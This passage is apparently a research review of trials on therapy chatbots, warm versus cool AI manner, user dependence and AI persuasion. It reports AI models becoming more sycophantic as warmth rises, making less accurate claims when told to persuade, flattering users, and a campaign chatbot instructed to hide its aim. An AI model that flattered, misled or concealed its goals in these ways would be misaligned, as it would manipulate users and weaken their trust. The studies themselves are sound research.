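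On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell by 3.6 points with the students and 1.9 with the chatbot. In the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than people who had no treatment. The students' group did do better when Huang and colleagues left out three participants who had dropped out, but that result is fragile because it depends on so few people.

The groups differed more clearly in how much people thought they had benefited. On a scale from 15 to 75, the students' patients rated their benefit at 63.7 on average and the chatbot's users at 54.0, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that people appreciated the human-written messages than that those messages reduced anxiety.

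This gap may reflect differences in content as well as in the bond. Both groups had CBT based on the same guidelines, but sessions had no fixed plan, so their content could differ. In interviews, participants described the students as better at emotional support, but also better at identifying irrational beliefs and suggesting new possibilities, which are matters of content. They found the chatbot formulaic. It ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was several generations old when the results appeared, so the gap may not hold for current models.

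*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial that compared AI support with digital workbooks. Both groups got CBT exercises, but only one had conversations. The AI group engaged more with the exercises and materials, but after six weeks their symptoms were no better than the workbook group's. This casts doubt on an idea both sides can accept, that a responsive companion helps by getting people to do the work. The extra engagement may have been too small or superficial to matter, or six weeks may have been too short for it to show. Within the AI group, people who used the personalised features more had larger falls in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

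In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, among 160 adults over two weeks. One followed a script, while the other used a language model to write some of its replies. Both included the same two exercises, challenging negative thoughts and listing things to be grateful for.

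Woebot's users could confirm whether it had summarised their problem correctly. The generative version was right 98% of the time and the scripted version 69%. Yet users rated their bond with both versions at 3.9 out of 5 and were about equally satisfied. Apparently a chatbot can misunderstand almost a third of the problems people describe without harming the bond. The researchers, who worked for Woebot's maker, did not recruit enough people to test differences statistically. They also did not report symptoms, so it is unknown whether the better understanding helped users.

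### Chatbots compared with no treatment

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot. It assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, or a waiting list. Therabot reduced the symptoms of all three problems more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The trial did not compare two kinds of content or two ways of delivering it.

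This is good evidence that using Therabot is better than waiting, but it doesn't show why. The researchers credit both the therapeutic content and the relationship, and recommend chatbots that combine "evidence-based techniques and important nonspecific factors". National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, lists the reasons they suggest for Therabot's success: its basis in established therapies, its availability at any hour, and its natural, personalised conversation. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional. The people on the waiting list had none of these, so any one of them, or the expectation of getting better, could account for the benefit.

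The missing comparison is with an equally warm chatbot that is available at the same hours but doesn't use CBT. Kuta and colleagues came close by including ChatGPT. If they had compared their therapy chatbot only with people who filled in questionnaires, they would have found an effect of 0.47 and could easily have attributed it to solution-focused therapy.

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot built on a specific theory for people who have been through a breakup. They assigned 254 adults either to a single conversation of about 20 minutes or to questionnaires only. The chatbot first asks what happened. It then looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", examines the evidence for it, gets the user to consider other explanations, and finally asks what has changed in their thinking. One call to the model writes each reply,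 and a separate call checks whether steps such as challenging the belief have taken place. Menzel and colleagues separated these tasks because a model that has to both comfort and challenge someone tends to default to comforting them.

After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group (d = 0.70), a large effect for one conversation. After about five weeks, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points (d = 0.26). The chatbot group had kept its gains while the control group had mostly caught up, so the conversation may have sped up a recovery already under way.

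People who reported a sudden insight during the conversation improved more, which gives some support to the designers' theory. Insight statistically accounted for about a third of the effect, although people who were already recovering may have been more likely to have an insight. Unlike the control group, the chatbot's users also saw their distress expressed as a "recovery score".

Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that their control group can't separate the effect of the belief-challenging sequence from the effects of disclosure, expectation or talking to something responsive. They propose comparing their chatbot with one that offers empathy without the rest of the protocol. If the two did equally well, that would count against the theory behind the sequence. The empathy ratings are another reason to include such a group, because people can evidently give a high rating after almost no interaction.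 Those who had only filled in questionnaires gave the app 4.8 for empathy and support, presumably out of 7, compared with 6.3 from those who had talked to the chatbot.

### What alliance scores predict

In the Swedish trial, users of both chatbots rated the alliance at about 22 out of 30 in the first week and 24 or 25 in the fourth, yet in the fourth week neither group was significantly better off than the waiting-list group. It is therefore risky to cite high alliance scores as a sign that a chatbot works, as chatbot makers often do.

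Within those groups, people with a better alliance tended to have less social anxiety after treatment (effect size 0.60). But the analysis included only 38 people, and p was .09, meaning a link at least this strong would appear about 9% of the time if none existed. An effect size of 0.60 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29, almost the same as the 0.278 found in face-to-face therapy, and reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 100 people. Hlynsson and colleagues also used alliance ratings from week 4, the last week of treatment, when early improvement could already have raised them.

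*Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample, 117 people with cancer, and measured the alliance well before the outcome. Participants used a relaxation app with a scripted chatbot called Lumy. Those with a better alliance in week 4 had slightly less distress in week 10, after adjustment for their distress, age, sex and expectations at the start. The correlation was −0.18, so the two measures shared about 3% of their variance. The adjustment did not cover distress in week 4, so early improvement could again explain some of the association.

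The separate parts of the alliance are more interesting than the total:

| Part of the alliance | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |

Users rated the bond higher than the goals or tasks, but it was the least related to how they felt six weeks later. The questionnaire's bond statements referred to the chatbot, Lumy, while its goal and task statements referred to the app, so people's opinion of the exercises predicted their distress somewhat better than their fondness for the chatbot did. Schläpfer and colleagues cite several studies that found the same pattern in other digital treatments.

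The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the difference between −0.10 and −0.20 could be due to chance. At least a quarter of users also gave the bond the maximum score, which makes it hard to distinguish between people on that measure and may have weakened its correlation. The Therabot team also collected alliance ratings but, as Schläpfer and colleagues point out, did not test whether they predicted recovery.

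Users can also bond with a chatbot because of its content. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 26 university students to use Woebot and another chatbot, Wysa, for two weeks each. In weekly interviews, 18 of them described at least a light bond with one of the two. Their reasons included the chatbot's caring manner, its casual way of talking, and whether its advice and activities seemed to work.

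Alliance scores may be a better indicator of how often people use a chatbot than of whether it helps them. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had talked to chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, about their mental health. People who used chatbots more often tended to report higher alliance scores, with correlations of 0.36 among students and 0.26 among the general public. Feeling a bond may lead people to return, or the bond may grow with repeated use. The survey did not measure symptoms, so it cannot rule out that some of the most frequent users kept coming back because they were not getting better.

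## What does added warmth do to users over time?

To find out how warmth affects chatbot users, researchers have to control how warm the AI is and then follow people for weeks. Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in spring 2025, with 2,028 UK adults.

### One model at five settings

To find their steering vector, v, Kirk and colleagues used three language models to write thousands of test conversations in which the same message received two replies, one relationship-seeking and the other formal and distant. Training then adjusted v so that adding it made the friendly replies more probable and the distant ones less probable, while subtracting it did the reverse. The model itself stayed the same. If h is the model's activations at the stage of processing where the researchers added v, the steered model continues from

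h + λv

instead of h, where λ is the multiplier that sets the dose.

The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves normally. Towards +1 it jokes more and acts more like a would-be friend, and towards −1 it becomes colder and more formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, but no less coherent.

About 400 people talked to each version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned topics at random. Half of the participants discussed emotional matters such as health, work and relationships, and the rest discussed UK policy, with the AI arguing in favour of a proposal. For some participants, chosen at random, the AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the others it started afresh each day. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one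 conversation and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

Of the participants who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the four-week trial, and dropout did not depend on which version they used. This makes the results much more reliable than those of most therapy chatbot trials, where dropout is often high.

### Effects of a warm manner

For their main results, Kirk and colleagues compared the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1). The table shows the average differences between warm and cool settings and between the two kinds of topic. All are in points on 0-to-100 scales, except emotional health, which is in standard deviations.

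| Outcome | Warm models compared with cool ones | Emotional topics compared with policy debates |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| AI seems more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
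| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

In the first session, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from people growing to like the cool ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warm and cool models at any stage.

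Warm models also made people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They improved mood slightly, but this effect shrank over the month. The mood result comes only from people who discussed emotional topics, because the policy group answered questions about the policy instead.

These effects did not extend to emotional or social health. The emotional health score combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, while the social health score covers loneliness and contact with other people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect is at most a quarter of the size researchers conventionally call small. For social health, the estimate was +0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.10.

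These results count against the simplest form of the relationship view, in which a caring manner is good for people by itself. They match the content view's prediction that extra warmth will raise users' ratings much more than it improves their symptoms. But none of the models delivered a treatment, so the trial can't test the more moderate theories of therapy, which suggest that warmth helps people carry out a treatment.

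A month with a warm model made people more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious (by 11 points) and that they really are conscious (by 5 points), though most still thought AI assistants are not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI is really conscious.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

The warmest model was not the most popular. Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues modelled this with a curve of the form

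b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

in which b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are negative. To see what such a curve does, take the invented values b₁ = 4, b₂ = −2 and b₃ = −2. Compared with the unsteered model, the five versions would then score −4, −2.25, 0, +1.25 and 0. At +1 the negative terms exactly cancel the positive one, so the warmest model does no better than the one nobody steered.

The example also shows a weakness of comparing warm models with cool ones. The two warm versions average about +0.6 and the two cool ones about −3.1, so most of the gap comes from people disliking coldness. A developer deciding whether to make an ordinary assistant warmer needs to compare the warm versions with 0, and the averages in the table may overstate the benefit.

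The peak may not be at exactly +0.5, since the researchers tested no levels between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1. It does seem to be close to the level of current assistants. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at +0.28.

Kirk and colleagues compare the decline at +1 to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may not accept an AI that claims to have had a childhood or expresses excessive emotion. Sycophancy can't fully explain why people liked warm models. It also increased with the dose, but it kept increasing beyond +0.5 while people's liking fell.

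### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler may still want to bet long after betting has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues argue that warm AI starts to separate wanting from liking. Over the month, people found the warm models less engaging and felt less understood by them, yet they grew sadder at parting and ended up more interested in AI companionship.

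Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Sadness also rose with cool models, though a little more slowly. Many people feel sad when a daily routine ends, so this is weaker evidence of dependence than a steady rise over four weeks would have been.

The researchers also estimated two trends for each person, one in how much the person liked the AI and one in how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. These trends divide people into four groups.

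| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% of people whose liking fell while their sadness rose. But liking fell for 41.1% of people and sadness rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.411 × 0.682) would show both by chance. The actual share is lower because liking and sadness tended to move together, so the group's existence alone isn't evidence of anything like addiction.

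The difference between warm and cool models is more informative, since people did not choose which they got. The combination of falling liking and rising sadness was about 4.3 percentage points more common with warm models. This is equivalent to one extra case for every 23 people who have a warm model instead of a cool one, which is the trial's best-known figure. The evidence for it is borderline, since the p-value was .025 in a test that looked only for an increase and would have been about .05 in a test that allowed for a change in either direction.

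The definition of a "case" is also debatable. The main classification depends only on whether each trend goes up or down, so somebody whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts as much as somebody who was bored with the AI but miserable without it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies showed neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. The figure of one in 23 is a reasonable early warning, but not a measure of how many users are addicted.

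Because people may not describe their feelings accurately, the trial ended with a test of behaviour. Participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did so. They had reported much more sadness at parting than the others (66 points compared with 36), which suggests that the choice reflects real feelings.

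The test's results on warmth were less clear. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. On average, the warm and cool models did not differ significantly. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some of them may have been giving an unfriendly AI one last chance.

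Politeness also explains some of the goodbyes, since people said goodbye even after a single conversation. Roughly 44% did so after a month, compared with 28% after a single conversation, which is about twice the odds.

### Topic compared with manner

The same trial also shows how the effects of the AI's manner compare with those of content, meaning what people talked about. Manner had a larger effect than topic on how people saw the AI, including whether they felt understood and thought of it as a friend. However, discussing emotional matters raised reliance on the AI about three times as much as a warm manner did, and it also increased interest in future AI companionship more.

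Part of the difference in reliance between the topics comes from the questions used to measure it. Participants reported whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice, and a debate about UK policy gives people less reason to do either. But the gap also grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even though the wording of the questions did not change.

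Emotional conversations lost their appeal over time, much as warm models did. People liked them better than policy debates at first but found them less helpful over the whole month. The emotional group also ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 (interval 0.01 to 0.11). This gap is very small, since the group's average member was still in better emotional health than about 48% of the policy group. The gap may exist because talking about problems every day keeps people's attention on them, which would also fit the slightly lower well-being that Luettgau and colleagues found right after advice conversations.

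The emotional group ended up about level with the people who had a single conversation, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional talk doesn't hurt people but takes time they could spend on something better.

This comparison is much weaker than the others because nobody assigned people at random to the long study or the short one. Both studies recruited from the same pool of volunteers, but people willing to turn up every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session. Adjusting for their health at the start removes only some of that difference.

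The long study also gave people a daily routine and regular pay. If these improved emotional health, they should have done so in both topic groups, so the emotional conversations must have cancelled the improvement. That would mean the conversations did harm rather than just failing to help. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a month of emotional conversations with an AI or a month of the same routine without them.

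The trial also bears on the view that neither manner nor content can be credited alone. If the two strengthen each other, a warm AI that discusses emotional matters should produce more cases of falling liking and rising sadness than the sum of their separate effects. Warm models produced one extra case per 23 people, and so did emotional topics. Added together, these effects would give one extra case per 11.5 people. Warm emotional conversations produced one extra case per 11 people compared with cool political ones, so manner and content seem to have had additive effects without interacting, at least for this outcome.

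### A friendlier voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied how a chatbot sounded as well as how it worded its replies. They assigned 981 people to converse with it for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

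In the paper's October 2025 revision, neither the manner nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. This result is less precise than Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth did not change social health, but agrees with it. With about 327 people for each manner, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/327)), or somewhat less after adjustment for people's starting scores. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 that separated emotional and political topics.

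Participants who talked to the chatbot more tended to do worse, whichever version they had. They chose how much to talk to it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, measuring chatbot use and loneliness repeatedly to test which leads to the other. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on connection. So lonely people probably do turn to chatbots, and chatbots may make some of them lonelier. Neither study shows that heavy use would stop being a problem if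 the chatbot were less friendly.

### Being remembered

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI summaries of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much people liked it or on their emotional and social health. People did notice the difference. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave it 84 points out of 100 when it had the summaries and 33 when it did not. Memory made the AI seem only 3 points more like a friend, compared with 14.5 for a warm manner.

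Warmth could make an AI seem to remember more than it did. Among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for remembering than those with a cool one. Users apparently find it hard to distinguish being known from being treated in a friendly way.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind focused mainly on personalisation. They had 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had no personal information, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

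People felt closer to the AI with each session, by 0.15 points on average, and about equally so for all three versions. They also found it more competent and useful as the days passed, whether or not it knew anything about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone talked to an AI, so the trial had no comparison group to measure how much ratings would drift just from answering the same questions every day.

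Closeness rose over the five days of the DeepMind trial, whereas the feeling of being understood fell over the four weeks of the steering trial. The two results may be compatible, because a bond could grow during the first few days and weaken over the following weeks. In the steering trial, Kirk and colleagues first asked their weekly questions after the fifth conversation, about when the DeepMind trial ended. However, the trials also differed in their models, topics and questions.

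Personalisation had more effect on how people used the conversation. When the AI remembered earlier sessions, people's disclosure of personal information increased faster over time, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. People may therefore not notice how much they are revealing.

On the first day, people using either personalised version were 0.34 to 0.39 points less inclined to take the AI's advice. The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so its effect must have come from its instructions on how to personalise replies. The gap narrowed later in the week, mainly for the version that used a questionnaire.

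The least expected result was that, after five days, users of the version without personal information and of the version with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Users of the version with a questionnaire profile did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a human confidant and can replace one, while an AI that draws on survey answers is obviously a machine. This doesn't explain why the version without personal information had the same effect as the version with memory.

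### Limits of the trials

The steering trial recruited a sample representative of UK adults by age, gender and race. Most were presumably in reasonable health, which left them little room to improve on a depression questionnaire. If the relationship view is right, a bond should help isolated people most, and an average over the general population is a poor test of that. The average could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users. Kirk and colleagues cite recent reports of mental health crises among chatbot users as evidence that such harm can happen.

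Participants also used an assigned AI on a fixed schedule. Ten minutes a day is too little to take much time from friends or sleep, so the trial could not reveal harm from using a companion for hours. People who seek out an AI companion may get more from it than paid volunteers do, or become more dependent on it. The trial by Fang and colleagues let participants decide how much to use the AI, which is more realistic but means the trial can't show what heavy use causes.

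The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was much smaller than the leading models of the time and much less capable than those of late 2026. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal activations they could alter, which ruled out the most capable commercial systems. People may have felt less understood over the weeks partly because the model's replies became predictable. A more capable model might hold their interest longer, which could make its warmth more beneficial or make people more attached to it.

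The most important limit for anyone deciding how an assistant should talk is that the steering vector changed several things at once. The warm models used gentler wording and more humour, but they also claimed to have feelings and a personal stake in the user, and they probably agreed with users more. Any of these could have caused the sadness at parting. An assistant that says "That sounds like a very hard few months" without adding "I was worried about you last night" might improve people's mood without making them miss it, but none of the five versions separated sympathetic wording from claims of feeling.

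## What changes a user's beliefs?

The evidence mostly favours the content view, which predicts that facts and arguments change a user's beliefs more than friendliness does. Researchers have tested this prediction on far more people than have taken part in trials of AI therapy.

### Taking a debunking conversation apart

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people name a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so a person who started 80% sure would typically end about 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later. It also held after a correction to the data in September 2026, which left 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

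The evidence could explain this result, but so could the attention users received. Many psychologists think conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, and a patient listener who takes someone's theory seriously might meet some of the same needs.

*Just the facts* (2025) tested the possible causes by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, with 1,297 people in eight groups. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told people that it aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, even though it could still sympathise, ask questions or appeal to values.

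With about 160 people per group, the experiment was large enough to detect whether an effect disappeared, but it may have been too small to detect modest differences between the versions that worked. Human-like warmth might therefore still increase the effect slightly.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) tested this more directly with 955 people. The researchers described the AI as either an AI tool or a human expert, and gave it either a human-like tone or a plainer one. Conspiracy beliefs fell in all versions, with no significant differences between them. If the groups were of equal size, each comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so any benefit from the tone or from describing the AI as human was probably small. The experiments on feeling heard found that a reply can feel more empathic when people think a human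 wrote it, but thinking so evidently doesn't make evidence much more convincing.

### Facts and listening in political arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, compared several ways of arguing. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the AI argued for it.

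The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The basic one, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points compared with a control group. An instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Two approaches that rely on understanding the other person did worse than the basic instruction: deep canvassing, in which the AI draws out people's views before it argues, and moral reframing, in which it connects the position to people's own values.

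The failure of AI deep canvassing doesn't show that listening never works, since human canvassers have durably changed attitudes through long personal conversations. The AI conversations averaged nine minutes, and asking questions may have taken up time the AI could have used to present evidence.

Conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The relationship could explain this difference, but so could the content, because an AI in conversation can make more points and answer objections.

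The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density, to find out what the successful conversations had in common. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change.

The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is wide, even though the study included 77,000 people, because the researchers calculated the correlation from averages rather than from individuals. They had randomised the instructions, so they averaged claims and opinions for each of the eight instructions, within four sets of conversations. A correlation of 0.76 based on eight points would ordinarily have an interval from about 0.12 to 0.95, and allowing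 for the uncertainty in each average widens it further.

The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is more certain, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. More claims therefore go with more persuasion, but it is unclear how closely the different instructions follow that pattern. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about the instructions could also have contributed.

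### AI against champion debaters

If claims are what persuade people, an AI should lose its advantage over humans when it has to make fewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this against 56 competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a big international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

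Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, the two sides tied (a difference of 0.0, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way). Its replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, whereas before they had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly.

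The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Short, slow replies could also have made the AI less pleasant to talk to, so the researchers compared how people rated the two versions.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Change when the AI had to write like a human |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | −11.8 |
| How much people learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
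| Human-likeness | +7.5 |

The ratings for information fell most, as the content view predicts. But the ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell more than half as much as the information ratings did, so the limit affected more than information. People may feel less understood by an AI that has less to say, in which case the content explains both changes. Or the poorer rapport may have caused some of the loss in persuasion.

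Other results from the same experiments support the first explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening in 71% of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the conversations based on facts.

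The number of claims is only part of the explanation, though. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, so additional claims probably matter less once there are many. The coached debaters also tied with the limited AI while making far fewer claims. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five, compared with the AI's 12. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or had some personal skill that a count of claims doesn't measure.

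### More claims, less truth

An AI's claims may persuade people even when they are inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

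False claims do not seem to explain the extra persuasion, even though an AI that invents evidence can invent whatever would be most convincing. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims also had no additional effect after accounting for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

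The debater experiments suggest that people can't easily tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. Content changes beliefs, but apparently a steady supply of plausible claims is enough to do so, whether or not they are true.

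### A warmer tone with the same arguments

None of the political experiments varied warmth by itself, but *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did, in an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same prepared arguments for everyone, but half the participants got a warm version that praised their questions and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether the assistant explained its points in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies.

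The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, as did adding only personal references. An assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Warmth therefore reduced persuasion by about 7 points without personal references and increased it by about 4 points with them. Because its effect depends on whether personal references are present, warmth can't be assigned a single share of the persuasive effect.

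People's decisions hardly depended on which version of the assistant they talked to. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

Praise and emojis are a rather shallow form of warmth, and they may have made the assistant seem less competent on a technical question. People rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly AI with a friendlier one. Most other persuasion experiments also use models that developers have trained to be polite. The evidence shows that warmth beyond ordinary politeness adds little to persuasion, but a rude or contemptuous AI might well persuade fewer people with the same facts.

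### Trust in the AI's motives

A relationship involves trust as well as warmth, and the same arguments can have quite different effects depending on trust. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label said it was an AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

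The chatbot and its instructions were identical in all three groups, so the difference must have come from people's beliefs about its motives, although those who knew its aim may also have steered the conversation differently. This is the best evidence against the view that content alone drives persuasion. It seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, in which people's conspiracy beliefs still weakened when they knew the AI wanted to change their minds. But people in the policy experiment also learned that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal, which is a better reason for distrust than an open attempt to persuade.

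Trust may also grow or shrink as people gain experience with an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so having been right before gave the AI no advantage.

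People trusted the AI at first and lost that trust only when they could see its mistakes. Bad advice worked about as well as good advice until somebody checked it, so this finding favours neither the relationship nor the quality of the content. Flattering the other person was the strategy most associated with success, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Praising somebody's reasoning is also partly a matter of tone and partly an endorsement of that reasoning.

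### Getting people to act

The evidence that information drives persuasion is much weaker for actions than for beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to use information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. An instruction that combined all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

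Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing the petition (0.05). One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had, perhaps because supporters needed a prompt to sign rather than more reasons.

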